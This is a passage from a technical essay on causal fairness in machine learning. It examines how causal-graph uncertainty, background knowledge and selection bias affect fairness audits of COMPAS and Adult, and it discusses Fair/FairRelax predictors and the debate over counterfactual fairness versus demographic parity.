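| Adult, total effect under GES | 0.157 to 0.196 | 0.157 |
| Adult, indirect discrimination under PC and FCI | −0.003 to 0.184 | −0.003 |
| Adult, indirect discrimination under GES | 0.119 or more | 0.119 |

Most of the reported spread in fairness conclusions disappears, but the disagreements about the direct edge in COMPAS and about education in Adult remain. Both concern relations that reasonable people could dispute.

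The remaining arrows, from age to race and from sex to race, are just as absurd if read literally, but their consequence is harmless. Treating age and sex as confounders means comparing defendants of the same age and sex, which is sensible whenever race is associated with age and sex for some reason other than race influencing them.

Simply forbidding the edges can be worse. As with the missing edge in the bank example, parent adjustment then has nothing to adjust for, so it returns the raw gap of 0.125. Simulating a change of race, by contrast, correctly leaves age and sex unchanged.

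### How selection can create such arrows

A dataset on defendants contains only people whom the police have arrested, so race and age can be associated in the data even if they are independent among residents. Suppose a county has two racial groups, and half of each group is under 30. Police arrest 30% of the younger members and 10% of the older members of the first group, but 10% of everybody in the second. Then 75% of the people arrested from the first group are under 30, compared with 50% from the second.

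Suppose also that 40% of younger and 20% of older arrestees reoffend, whatever their race. The reoffending rate is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 35% in the first group and 30% in the second. If the graph has the arrow race → age, this five-point gap counts as indirect discrimination through age, even though there is no gap among people of the same age.

Unequal arrest rates create this association only when the ratio between the groups' rates differs by age. If police had arrested 15% of younger and 5% of older members of the second group, 75% of those arrested in each group would be young, and the association would not appear.

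Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, turn this into a general objection to causal models of fairness. Most such models assume independent background terms and a protected attribute without causes. Together these imply ignorability, which means that the features people would have had under A = a are independent of their actual A:

X(a) ⊥ A for every a

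A randomised trial guarantees this by assigning A at random. In a study of law school applicants, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the entrance test, and would on average look like the women who did apply. But Fawkes and colleagues point out that in the 1950s, most of them would probably not have gone to college.

Let S = 1 for people in the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds in the general population and prove that a model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals for the selected people only if ignorability also holds among them. This requires, for all a, a′ and x,

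P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

In the county example, police arrest 30% of the younger members of the first group and 20% of that group as a whole, so the left side is 1.5. If those younger members had belonged to the second group, police would have arrested 10% of them, the same rate as for that whole group, so the right side is 1 and the condition fails. If the second group's arrest rates were instead 15% for younger members and 5% for older ones, the right side would be 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 and the condition would hold. But this requires the two ratios to be exactly equal, the kind of coincidence that faithfulness rules out.

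Selection is a strong explanation for the arrow between race and sex in COMPAS, but only one possible explanation for the arrow between race and age. A baby's sex hardly depends on its race, so almost all of any association between race and sex among defendants must arise after birth, and arrest is an obvious possible source. The same reasoning suggests that sex and age became associated in the Adult dataset because of differences in who survived and who entered the survey. Migration and birth rates, however, can give racial groups different age distributions before anyone is arrested. An analyst could find out how much selection adds to the association between race and age by comparing the defendants with county census figures.

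If selection depends only on race and recorded variables such as age, comparing people who match on the recorded variables removes the selection bias. If it also depends on something unrecorded, adjustment may fail. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives an example in which authorities examine only some people for drugs. Race and an unrecorded factor H both influence who is examined, and H also influences drug use. Among the people examined, race then becomes associated with both H and drug use, even if race has no effect on drug use. If race does have an effect, the usual adjustments cannot separate it from the effect of selection. The 0.050 in COMPAS is therefore the most defensible of the reported total effects, but it too could be partly or wholly due to selection.

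### Resampling the data and pooling the graphs

Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues ran each algorithm once per dataset, so their ranges don't account for the graphs that other samples might have produced. The five-step audit by Valério and colleagues covers this sampling uncertainty as well as the uncertainty those ranges capture.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking records at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original.
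2. Learn a CPDAG from it with BOSS (best order score search), which searches over orderings of the variables for the graph with the best score.
3. List every DAG that the CPDAG represents and add them all to a common pool. Repeat from step 1, usually 100 times.
4. Fit structural equations to each DAG, using the bootstrap sample it came from.
5. Compute each test person's counterfactual features under each DAG and run the classifier on them.

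The main result is the positive switch rate, the share of people with a negative prediction whose prediction becomes positive when A changes. The negative switch rate is the share of positive predictions that become negative. Valério and colleagues compute both rates for each DAG and report the mean and a 95% interval over the pool.

They also measure how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow e appears in a share p of the DAGs, its entropy is

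H_e = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An arrow's entropy, H_e, is largest when p is one half and zero when the arrow is always present or always absent. The total entropy is the sum of H_e over all arrows that appear in the pool, divided by the number of those arrows times ln 2, so it lies between 0 and 1. A second version uses only the subgraphs formed by A and its descendants.

In the synthetic experiment, the positive switch rates were as follows, with intervals in brackets.

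| Classifier | No background knowledge | A placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.210 (0 to 0.678) | 0.595 (0.503 to 0.712) |
| Random forest | 0.221 (0 to 0.700) | 0.577 (0.500 to 0.733) |
| Logistic regression | 0.205 (0 to 0.600) | 0.579 (0.500 to 0.667) |

All three classifiers look about a third as unfair without background knowledge as with it. The pool does not support reading 0.210 as a best guess that allows for uncertainty about the graph.

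### What the pooled average measures

The 100 bootstrap samples produced two CPDAGs and a total of 327 DAGs. With three variables, these counts are possible only if 91 samples gave a CPDAG representing three DAGs and nine gave one representing six (91 × 3 + 9 × 6 = 327). The first CPDAG is the undirected path A – X1 – X2, and in the second, every pair of variables is adjacent.

A comes first in 109 DAGs, 91 from one of the three DAGs on the path and 18 from two of the six others. In 18 more, A affects one of the features. In the remaining 200 it affects neither, so changing A has no effect and the switch rate is zero.

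Placing A first leaves exactly the 109 graphs in which A is a cause of both features. Their mean switch rate under gradient boosting is 0.595. If all the other graphs gave zero, the mean over the whole pool would be

0.595 × 109 / 327 = 0.198

The reported mean is 0.210. The 18 graphs in which A affects one feature can account for the difference if their switch rate averages about 0.21. The first mean is therefore mostly a count of how often A comes first among the listed graphs, without weighting the graphs by their probability.

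If the dataset also included an effect of X2 that the classifier ignores, A would be a cause in only one of the four DAGs on the longer path, and the mean would fall to about 0.15. Such an irrelevant variable can therefore change the mean, just as recording loan repayment changed the share of graphs in which the bank is fair.

The interval from 0 to 0.678 is more informative because it includes both possibilities, but such an interval can miss one of them when the dataset has more variables. On an undirected path of 50 variables with A at one end, A is a cause in only one of the 50 possible DAGs. An interval that leaves out the highest 2.5% of values excludes that DAG, so the audit reports a switch rate of exactly zero, even though the data fit that DAG as well as the other 49. Reporting the smallest and largest values, as IDA does for total effects, avoids this.

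### Weighting graphs by probability

Bayesian model averaging does weight graphs by probability. Each graph G starts with a prior probability P(G), and the data D update it:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

The averaged estimate is the sum of P(G | D) × U(G) over all graphs, where U(G) is the unfairness under graph G and D is the data. The Bayesian information criterion approximates ln P(D | G), so if two graphs have the same prior and their scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring graph gets about 20 times (e³) the weight.

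This handles limited samples well, since the weight of a poorly fitting equivalence class shrinks as records accumulate. It cannot handle undirected edges in the same way. Under the usual scores, every DAG in a class has the same P(D | G), so the data cancel out of any comparison within the class:

P(G₁ | D) / P(G₂ | D) = P(G₁) / P(G₂)

On the path A – X1 – X2, the averaged switch rate is about 0.595 × w, where w is the share of the class's prior probability that the analyst gives to the graph with A first. If the analyst gives each graph in the class an equal share, w is 1/3 and the switch rate is 0.20. If A is a person's sex at birth and the features are test scores, the scores cannot have caused A, so w should be 1 and the switch rate is 0.595. If the analyst left w at 1/3, more data would not correct the error.

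The Bayesian average at least makes this choice explicit, whereas in the pooled bootstrap the number of DAGs in each class determines it. Bootstrap frequencies are also not posterior probabilities. The algorithm returned the same CPDAG in 91 of 100 samples, which shows that its output is stable under resampling, but not that the CPDAG is correct.

### The bootstrapped audit on COMPAS and Adult

For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues kept the 6,150 defendants who identified as African-American or Caucasian. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from age, sex, four counts of earlier offences or convictions, and the severity of the current charge, but not race. They then audited the classifiers twice, the first time without background knowledge. The second audit assumed that race, age and sex come before all other variables in the causal order and have no edges among them, which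 excludes the arrows that produced the spread in the other study.

This knowledge reduced uncertainty about the graph as a whole, with total entropy falling from 0.588 to 0.262, but the entropy around race and its descendants, the part that matters for fairness, rose from 0.259 to 0.329. A likely reason is that race can be an effect of other variables in the first audit, in which case it has few or no descendants to be uncertain about. Once race comes first, the algorithm has to determine which variables it affects.

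Despite the higher entropy around race, the intervals for the switch rates shrank.

| Classifier | Caucasian to African-American: switch to "will reoffend" | African-American to Caucasian: switch to "will not reoffend" |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.422 (0.417 to 0.423) | 0.372 (0.367 to 0.373) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.288 (0.288 to 0.288) | 0.282 (0.282 to 0.282) |
| Logistic regression | 0.265 (0.245 to 0.291) | 0.391 (0.374 to 0.417) |

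Valério and colleagues conclude that the audit identifies the classifiers' bias with high confidence, but much of that confidence comes from their assumptions. They assume linear structural equations, and in a linear model a person's counterfactual features depend on the graph only through the parents of the protected attribute A. In the second audit, race has no parents in any of the 352 graphs, so nearly all the graphs should give the same counterfactuals, apart from missing edges and chance differences between the bootstrap samples. The narrow intervals confirm this but do not test whether the true relationships are linear.

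The intervals also don't account for selection or hidden common causes, because BOSS assumes there are none. If police attention creates an association between race and an unrecorded cause of earlier convictions, every graph in the pool can be wrong in the same direction, and resampling the same defendants will not reveal the error.

The switch rates are much larger than the other study's total effect of 0.050 to 0.125, but the two results do not conflict. The total effect is on recorded violent reoffending, while the switch rates are for a classifier's predictions of any reoffending. A classifier's cutoff can also turn a small difference in scores into a larger difference in predictions, as it did at the bank.

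On the Adult dataset, Valério and colleagues used only ten bootstrap samples. Without background knowledge, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When they placed age, native country, race and sex before the other variables, with no edges among the four, the audit indicated with high confidence that the classifiers are unfair to women. The conclusion about the same classifiers changed with the assumptions, as in the synthetic experiment.

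Entropy rose on Adult when they added the order. They suggest that auditors could use such changes to judge whether the data support a new assumption, taking a fall in entropy as a sign that they do and a rise as a sign that they don't. But entropy measures how much an assumption narrows the pool of graphs, and the synthetic experiment shows that a false assumption can narrow it just as much as a true one. Placing A first reduced the total entropy from 0.766 to 0.367. Placing X2 first instead would also leave 109 graphs, and because the two ends of the path A – X1 – X2 are interchangeable, the entropy would again be 0.367. A would affect nothing in 100 of those graphs, however, so the audit would find almost no discrimination.

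### Testing verdicts against known graphs

COMPAS and Adult can't show how often background knowledge leads to the right verdict, because their true causal graphs are unknown. In their 2024 workshop paper *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt therefore generated data from eight known graphs with 5 to 37 variables. Five of the graphs are standard test cases for causal discovery algorithms, and the researchers built the other three. In each graph, they chose some variables without causes as the sensitive attributes and one variable without effects as the target.

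They drew 30 samples at each of three sizes: 500, 1,000 and 10,000 records. From each sample they learned graphs with a version of PC, with LiNGAM and with hill climbing, a score-based search that changes one edge at a time. They ran each algorithm with and without the background knowledge that a fairness auditor normally has, namely that other variables cannot influence the sensitive ones and that the target cannot influence anything. The table gives correct and wrong edges as a percentage of the number of edges in the true graph.

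| Algorithm | Correct, without knowledge | Correct, with knowledge | Wrong, without knowledge | Wrong, with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

Background knowledge removed many wrong edges under every algorithm. PC gained the least, partly because this version applied the knowledge only after it had oriented the v-structures. By then a faulty test may already have drawn an arrow that the knowledge forbids. Hill climbing never considers a forbidden arrow. (The figures for PC are not strictly comparable, because Cohausz and colleagues scored it against a CPDAG that itself changes with the background knowledge.)

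With background knowledge, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 records raised correct edges from 62% to 71%, but it also raised wrong edges from 35% to 41%. The paper reports that at 500 records, background knowledge reduced correct edges from 54% to 49%. The 49% figure is doubtful because the average with background knowledge is 61% over sample sizes but 66% over algorithms, and the two should agree since every algorithm ran at every size.

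Cohausz and colleagues then checked whether the learned graphs gave the right verdict on each sensitive variable. They distinguish four cases:

- Problematic: the sensitive variable affects the target, directly or through other variables.
- Unproblematic: nothing connects the two.
- Blocked: the sensitive variable affects a feature that is correlated with the target but does not cause it. For example, a professor grades one sex unfairly in one course, and motivation influences grades both there and in a second course. The target is the grade in the second course, which is fair.
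- Opposing effects: the same situation with motivation unrecorded. Sex then appears to affect the second grade along two paths with opposite signs.

The last two cases matter because removing the sensitive variable can do harm. If a model predicts the second grade from the first without using the student's sex, it cannot correct for the professor's bias, and its predictions will repeat that bias.

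Hill climbing with background knowledge identified just over 75% of the problematic variables, 67% of the blocked ones and about 35% of those with opposing effects. Even the best algorithm thus missed up to a quarter of the sensitive variables that affect the target. The algorithms often classified variables with opposing effects as problematic, which at least flags them for an auditor. Background knowledge improved the verdicts overall, but less than it improved the graphs. The longer journal version, *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* (2025), also finds that such knowledge makes the graphs more accurate and improves the fairness assessment.

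The test favoured background knowledge because the researchers chose sensitive variables that had no causes in the true graph, which made the knowledge always correct, and because the samples were not selected in a way that associates one sensitive variable with another. In COMPAS, race, age and sex would all count as sensitive, and the rule that other variables cannot influence sensitive ones would not settle the edges among these three. Changing those edges moved indirect discrimination from −0.064 to 0.096.

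## Building predictors only from features the protected attribute cannot affect

A developer building a model can restrict it to features that the protected attribute, A, cannot affect in any causal graph that fits the data. The model is then counterfactually fair whichever of those graphs is true, by the lemma of Kusner and colleagues. In 2022, Zuo and colleagues showed how to find these features in a CPDAG or MPDAG.

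### Sorting the features

The features fall into three groups. Definite descendants descend from the protected attribute A in every graph in the class, definite non-descendants in none, and possible descendants in some but not all.

Suppose the bank has recorded each applicant's religion (A), neighbourhood (C), school (D), credit score (S) and years in employment (E). The CPDAG has two undirected edges, A – C and A – D, and three arrows, C → S, D → S and E → S. The two undirected edges have four possible orientations, but C → A ← D would create a new v-structure, so three graphs remain.

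| Graph | Descendants of A |
|---|---|
| A → C and A → D | C, D, S |
| C → A → D | D, S |
| D → A → C | C, S |

Neighbourhood and school are possible descendants of the protected attribute A, and years in employment is a definite non-descendant. Credit score is a definite descendant, even though the CPDAG has no arrow leading out of A.

Listing every graph in a large class is impossible, so Zuo and colleagues use a shortcut called the critical set. The critical set of A with respect to a feature T contains the first variable after A on each chordless path that could run causally from A to T. A path is chordless if no edge joins two variables that are not next to each other on the path.

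This set is useful because if the first edge of a chordless path from A points away from A, the remaining edges must too. Suppose A – V – W – T is such a path and A → V in some graph of the class. A and W are not adjacent, so W → V would create a new v-structure at V, and the edge must be V → W. The same reasoning gives W → T. Conversely, if T descends from A in some graph, the shortest directed path from A to T is chordless and starts with an arrow into the critical set. T therefore descends from A in exactly those graphs where A has an arrow into at least one member of the set.

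It remains to check whether all members of the critical set could be parents of A at once. They could not if the graph already has an arrow from A to one of them, or if two of them are not adjacent, because those two would form a new v-structure at A. This gives the criterion:

| Critical set of A with respect to T | Status of T |
|---|---|
| Empty | Definite non-descendant |
| A has an arrow into at least one member | Definite descendant |
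| A has no arrow into any member, and two members are not adjacent | Definite descendant |
| A has no arrow into any member, and all members are adjacent to one another | Possible descendant |

Fang and colleagues had proved this for CPDAGs, and Zuo and colleagues extended it to MPDAGs.

For the bank's credit score (S), the chordless paths from A are A – C → S and A – D → S, so the critical set is {C, D}. Credit score is a definite descendant because neighbourhood (C) and school (D) are not adjacent. For neighbourhood, the only chordless path is the edge A – C, so the critical set is {C}. A single variable can always be a parent of A, so neighbourhood is only a possible descendant. No path can be causal from A to E, because the last arrow points from E to S.

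Adding an undirected edge C – D between neighbourhood and school would change the result. A, C and D would then form a triangle that we can orient in six ways. In two of them, both C and D point into A, and credit score is not a descendant of A. The critical set would still be {C, D}, but its members would be adjacent, so credit score would become a possible descendant.

### Two predictors

Zuo and colleagues propose two predictors based on this sorting. Fair uses only the definite non-descendants, so the lemma applies whichever graph in the class is true. FairRelax also uses the possible descendants, which improves accuracy but loses the guarantee.

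In the bank's original graph, Fair would use only years in employment, while FairRelax would add neighbourhood and school. Either of these two could be unaffected by religion, but at least one of them descends from it in each of the three graphs, so FairRelax is certain to use a descendant of religion. The criterion doesn't reveal this because it classifies features one at a time.

To test the predictors, Zuo and colleagues generated 100 random graphs at each of four sizes, with twice as many arrows as variables. Every relation was linear, with a weight between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. They drew 1,000 records from each graph, chose A and the outcome at random, and fitted linear regressions. They defined unfairness as the average absolute change in a person's prediction when A changes and their background terms stay the same. The table shows the results for ten variables, with accuracy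 measured by root mean squared error (RMSE).

| Predictor | Features used | Unfairness | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All, including A | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Unaware | All except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| FairRelax | Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Oracle | Non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
| Fair | Definite non-descendants | 0 | 1.137 |

Fair's error is 0.516 higher than the full model's. Most of this increase would remain even if the graph were known, because many useful features descend from A. Oracle, which uses the true graph, still has an error 0.444 higher than the full model's. With 30 variables, uncertainty about the graph accounts for more of the increase, about 40%. The increase also depends on the data. In a second simulation with nonlinear relations, the RMSE was 4.03 for the full model and 4.10 for Fair, a difference of less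 than 2%.

FairRelax's average unfairness of 0.023 is misleadingly low. The standard deviation across the 100 graphs is 0.123, more than five times the average. Since unfairness cannot be negative, it must have exceeded 0.6 in at least one graph, which is more than twice the full model's average. A developer with a single dataset cannot tell whether it comes from a graph where FairRelax is very unfair.

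Background knowledge makes FairRelax fairer, but large improvements can require a lot of it. In another experiment with 30 variables, unfairness was 0.080 when the true directions of 10% of the undirected edges were known, 0.056 when 60% were known, and zero when all were known.

### When the graph comes from data

These results don't reflect errors in causal discovery, because Zuo and colleagues derived each CPDAG from the true graph instead of learning it from the 1,000 records. They justified this by arguing that current algorithms recover the CPDAG accurately from large samples. Given the true CPDAG, the lemma guarantees Fair's result of zero.

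In an appendix, they repeat the experiment with graphs learned by GES, and Fair is no longer perfectly fair. Su and colleagues also ran Fair on learned graphs to compare it with their own method, which bounds unfairness instead of excluding features. They learned the graphs from 2,000 records using the PC algorithm with a threshold of 0.01.

| Variables | Full model, GES experiment | Fair, GES experiment | Full model, PC experiment | Fair, PC experiment |
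|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.079 | 0.102 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.066 | 0.211 | 0.057 |
| 30 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.124 | 0.073 |
| 40 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.152 | 0.070 |

Fair removed between 61% and 75% of the full model's unfairness in the first experiment and between 41% and 73% in the second, although in theory it should have removed all of it.

The two experiments are not directly comparable. Su and colleagues used binary variables and a neural network with two hidden layers. They also measured unfairness within subgroups defined by two of the features, whereas Zuo and colleagues compared each person's predictions. But in both experiments, Oracle used the same data and type of model as Fair and had zero unfairness, so Fair's remaining unfairness must come from the learned graphs.

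In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, FairRelax's unfairness more than tripled at every graph size when learned graphs replaced the true ones, rising from 0.023 to 0.084 with ten variables. These results don't support their conclusion that it performs about the same on both. Fair, which excludes the possible descendants, was almost as unfair on the learned ten-variable graphs, at 0.079. Excluding them reduces unfairness only slightly here because most of it comes from true descendants that the learned graph wrongly shows as definite non-descendants.

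The errors also reduce accuracy. With 20 variables, Fair's RMSE was 0.105 higher than Oracle's when the CPDAG was correct and 0.175 higher when GES had learned the graph. So a learned graph can leave out harmless features and let in harmful ones. Both simulations were also fairly easy for the algorithms, because no arrow had a weight below 0.5. Real influences can be much weaker, like the loan officers' ten-point bias.

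Su and colleagues also tested Fair on real datasets, drawing the "true" graph at random from the learned CPDAG. Fair's unfairness should then be zero, because definite non-descendants are non-descendants in every graph the CPDAG represents. But they report an unfairness of 0.188 on COMPAS, compared with 0.232 for the model that uses every attribute. They may have relearned Fair's graph from the training records alone. If so, leaving out 30% of the defendants changed the graph enough to remove most of Fair's protection.

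### If nothing causes the protected attribute

Zuo and colleagues show that assuming A has no causes in the graph removes all possible descendants. Every edge at A then points away from it, so any chordless path that could run causally from A starts with an arrow, and its remaining edges must also point away from A, as before. Every feature is therefore either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant. In the bank's original graph, the assumption gives A → C and A → D, so only the first of the three graphs remains. Fair and FairRelax become the same predictor, using the same features as Oracle. Edges elsewhere may stay undirected without affecting the choice of features.

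If we also assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, we can find these features without learning a graph. Given its parents, the protected attribute A is independent of exactly the features it cannot affect. If A has no parents, the permitted features are those independent of A.

The features that A cannot affect are also jointly independent of A. Every path from A to one of them starts with an arrow out of A but later has an arrow pointing back towards A, so it contains a collider that blocks it. Any prediction computed from these features is therefore also independent of A and satisfies demographic parity. The causal assumptions explain why independence from A means that A has no effect, but they no longer help select the features.

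Zuo and colleagues made this assumption in their experiment on real data about 395 students and their mathematics grades. The protected attribute was sex. In the graph they learned with GES, sex affects only weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. The Fair model used all the other features and was almost as accurate as the full model, with an RMSE of 3.51 compared with 3.49. Its reported unfairness was zero, versus 0.761 for the full model.

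But that zero is not evidence of fairness, because the researchers simulated the students' counterfactuals from a graph in the same learned class. If GES had missed an effect of sex on another feature, the simulation would have left it out too. GES easily misses weak links in so few records, so a better check would be to test whether Fair's predictions are independent of sex in the original data.

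### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

A more general result holds when A has no causes and shares no hidden cause with the features. In that case every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, including one that uses descendants of A and cancels their effects. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove this by averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a:

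P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a)

The left side is the observed rate in group a. Under the assumption, people in group a would have had the same distribution of features as group a′ if their A had been a′. The right side is therefore the observed rate in group a′. Fawkes and colleagues proved the same result a few months earlier.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in a model of the Berkeley case without confounding, a test of demographic parity is also a test of counterfactual fairness. Under that model, the overall gap in admission rates is enough to reject counterfactual fairness, whatever the rates within departments, because the definition counts the influence of sex on the choice of department as unfair unless the analyst uses a path-specific version.

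The dispute is about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter also claim that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. In their proof, they define the person's background variable to be the prediction itself. Parity makes this variable independent of A, as a background variable should be. The new predictor returns this variable, so changing A does not change its output.

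Silva replies that calling a prediction a background variable does not make it one. How a person's prediction would change with a different A depends on how their features would change, which cannot be inferred from parity. His standardised test score satisfies parity by construction, but it is counterfactually fair only if everyone would have kept the same relative position within the other sex. He accepts the first result for predictors that use only background terms. He also accepts that parity can be sufficient under strong enough assumptions about the equations, but the conclusion then depends on those assumptions.

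The disagreement is about who may choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with demographic parity can fail to be counterfactually fair under a model that has already been specified, but their theorem lets the analyst build the model after the predictor. If a causal model is a claim about the world, the analyst may not do this, and Silva is right that the two criteria differ. If analysts could do this, a bank could declare that its standardised score measures "true creditworthiness" and call itself fair.

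Still, their construction exposes a practical problem. Silva himself stresses that even experiments cannot settle some counterfactual assumptions, so an auditor who sees only the data might be unable to refute a bank's convenient causal model. A claim of counterfactual fairness is therefore only as credible as the independent reasons for believing the model.

Fair is less open to this abuse because it requires neither equations nor inferred background variables. Under faithfulness, a feature that is independent of A is unaffected by it. The two criteria therefore coincide for single features but not for predictors. The standardised score satisfies parity, but Fair excludes it because it uses a descendant of sex.

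The result that both sides accept can also help find mistakes. Rosenblatt and Witter used data on American law students to test two of Kusner and colleagues' predictors, both of which should satisfy parity. The first infers a hidden variable for each student's knowledge, and its predictions did not differ significantly between groups defined by race and sex (p = 0.95). The second uses what remains of students' grades and test scores after subtracting the estimated effects of race and sex, and it clearly violated parity (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). The remainders differed between the groups, so they cannot have been the independent background terms that the method requires.

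Rosenblatt and Witter also report that a predictor based on non-descendants fails parity. But they considered suitable features too rare in practice and instead used every feature except race and sex, so their result does not test Fair. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace the approach they used.

### Ancestry and religion

Zuo and colleagues support their assumption with the example of sex, which education and salary cannot cause. They recognise that religion is harder, because a person's place of origin can influence it. Following Kusner and colleagues, they answer that place of origin should then be protected too. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, says the definition never required this. In his view, whether to protect a cause of A is a value judgement the developer has to make.

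The features a bank can use depend on which attributes it chooses to protect. If people adopt their neighbours' religion, and religion does not affect where they live, software that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, even if followers of one religion score lower on average. If the bank also protects neighbourhood, it has to drop neighbourhood and everything neighbourhood affects. But neighbourhood has its own causes, such as parents' income, so the bank has to decide whether to protect those.

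Fawkes and colleagues doubt that there is a good place to stop adding protected attributes when one of them is race. In America, a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race only moves the problem back a generation, since their race is correlated with the same things. One could argue that these differences are part of what race means there, in which case a fair predictor should correct for them. If race means something narrower, the differences are not effects of it, and a graph with an arrow from race to family wealth is wrong.

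If the CPDAG has no arrows into A, wrongly assuming that A has no causes can make Fair less accurate, but Fair remains counterfactually fair. Under this assumption, Fair uses only the features that are independent of A. By faithfulness, every true descendant of A is dependent on it, whether or not A has causes, so Fair excludes them all. Fair also excludes some harmless features. In the example where people take up their neighbours' religion, it would drop neighbourhood even though religion does not affect it. Hidden common causes of A and a feature have the same consequence, because they make the feature dependent on A and so lead Fair to exclude it.

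Sometimes the data contradict the assumption that no other variable causes A. If neighbourhood and parents' religion are unrelated and both influence an applicant's religion, they form a v-structure, and the CPDAG has two arrows pointing into A. Meek's procedure then rejects the assumption. An analyst might keep the assumption by deleting the arrows, as Su and colleagues did in their experiments on real data. This is risky because a faulty test can reverse an arrow. If religion really influences neighbourhood but the learned graph has the arrow reversed, deleting it makes neighbourhood look unconnected to religion, and Fair will use it. Testing each feature for independence from A would have excluded neighbourhood.

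### Data selected by arrest

Zuo and colleagues also assume that neither A nor any feature affects who enters the dataset. Arrest data violate this assumption. In the county where arrest rates differed by race and age, race does not affect age, yet the two are dependent among defendants. If we assume that race has no causes, the graph must contain race → age, so Fair drops age.

This loses important information, because younger defendants there reoffend twice as often as older ones. A predictor that used only age would be counterfactually fair, since changing a defendant's race would not change their age, but it would violate parity among defendants. Fawkes and colleagues prove a general result for attributes, such as sex at birth, that are close to random in the whole population. Counterfactually fair predictors all satisfy parity in the selected data only if selection leaves the attribute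 independent of the features people would have had under each value of it.

Their condition on selection requires that a person's chance of being in the dataset, relative to their group's average, stay the same if their sex changes. This can also be tested using only census figures and the rules for entering the dataset. Women's overall chance of being in the Adult dataset was about 0.475 times that of men. Some women were certain to be included because they met its fixed rules on hours and earnings. To satisfy the condition, their probability of being included as men would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible. Therefore, no model in which sex has no causes and the background terms are independent can give the right counterfactuals for Adult.

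Selection can also hide a real effect, which is worse for fairness. Suppose heavier policing has given 40% of the first group a criminal record, compared with 20% of the second. Police then make arrests at these rates:

| | With a record | Without a record |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 30% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 5% |

In the first group, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of members have a record and are arrested, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% have no record and are arrested. In the second, the shares are 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. Half the defendants in each group therefore have a record. Police arrest members of the first group more readily, including many who have no record, and this conceals the effect of the earlier policing. Criminal records then look independent of race among defendants, so Fair will use them.

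Such an exact balance violates faithfulness, but a rough balance is enough to mislead an algorithm in a limited sample. With 395 defendants split equally between the groups, a test at the 0.01 threshold would detect even a 13-point difference in the share with a record only about half the time.

Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar problem in law school admissions. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study. People with the disability who still apply are probably exceptional, so their grades may look much like other applicants' grades. Fawkes and colleagues argue that a standard causal model would then treat such an applicant as average. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can give the applicant credit if its model assumes that nobody would have had lower grades without the disability. Fair has no such model. If grades look independent of disability among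 applicants, Fair uses them unadjusted, so two applicants with the same grades get the same prediction even if one had half the time to study.

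## Bounding unfairness across the class and training against the worst case

Fair discards every feature that the protected attribute, A, might affect, which can leave a model with little information for making predictions. A developer can instead keep all the features and train the model so that changing A changes its predictions only slightly. How much the predictions change depends on the causal graph, so the developer has to decide how to treat several possible graphs at once.

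Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) did this in *When Worlds Collide* with causal models that they wrote by hand. For a person with features x and attribute a, let x_j(a′) be the features that model j gives this person after A changes to a′. A predictor f is approximately counterfactually fair under model j if, for every person,

|f(x, a) − f(x_j(a′), a′)| ≤ ε

Training adds a penalty for each causal model under which the gap exceeds ε. This produces one predictor for all the causal models, so the developer doesn't have to choose among them.

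The tax example shows why the tolerance ε is necessary. Suppose that in one model, being a local raises a person's income by 0.2, and in another, nationality has no effect on income. Let the score be bI + cN, where I is income and N is nationality. Changing N changes the score by 0.2b + c under the first model and by c under the second. Both changes are zero only if b and c are zero, so exact fairness under both models means ignoring income. With ε = 0.05, b can be as large as 0.5 if c is −0.05.

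Chikahara groups this work with methods that use manually designed candidate graphs. It covers only the candidates the developer lists, and the developer may not have thought of the right one. Later methods replace the list with a CPDAG or MPDAG.

### When the data determine the effect on a prediction

In their 2024 work, Zuo and colleagues train a model on all the features and penalise violations of interventional fairness. They minimise

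prediction error + λ × distance between P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x)) and P(Ŷ | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x))

A larger λ makes the model fairer and usually less accurate. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two predictions are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within one set of predictions plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. The paper uses a Gaussian kernel, for which the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

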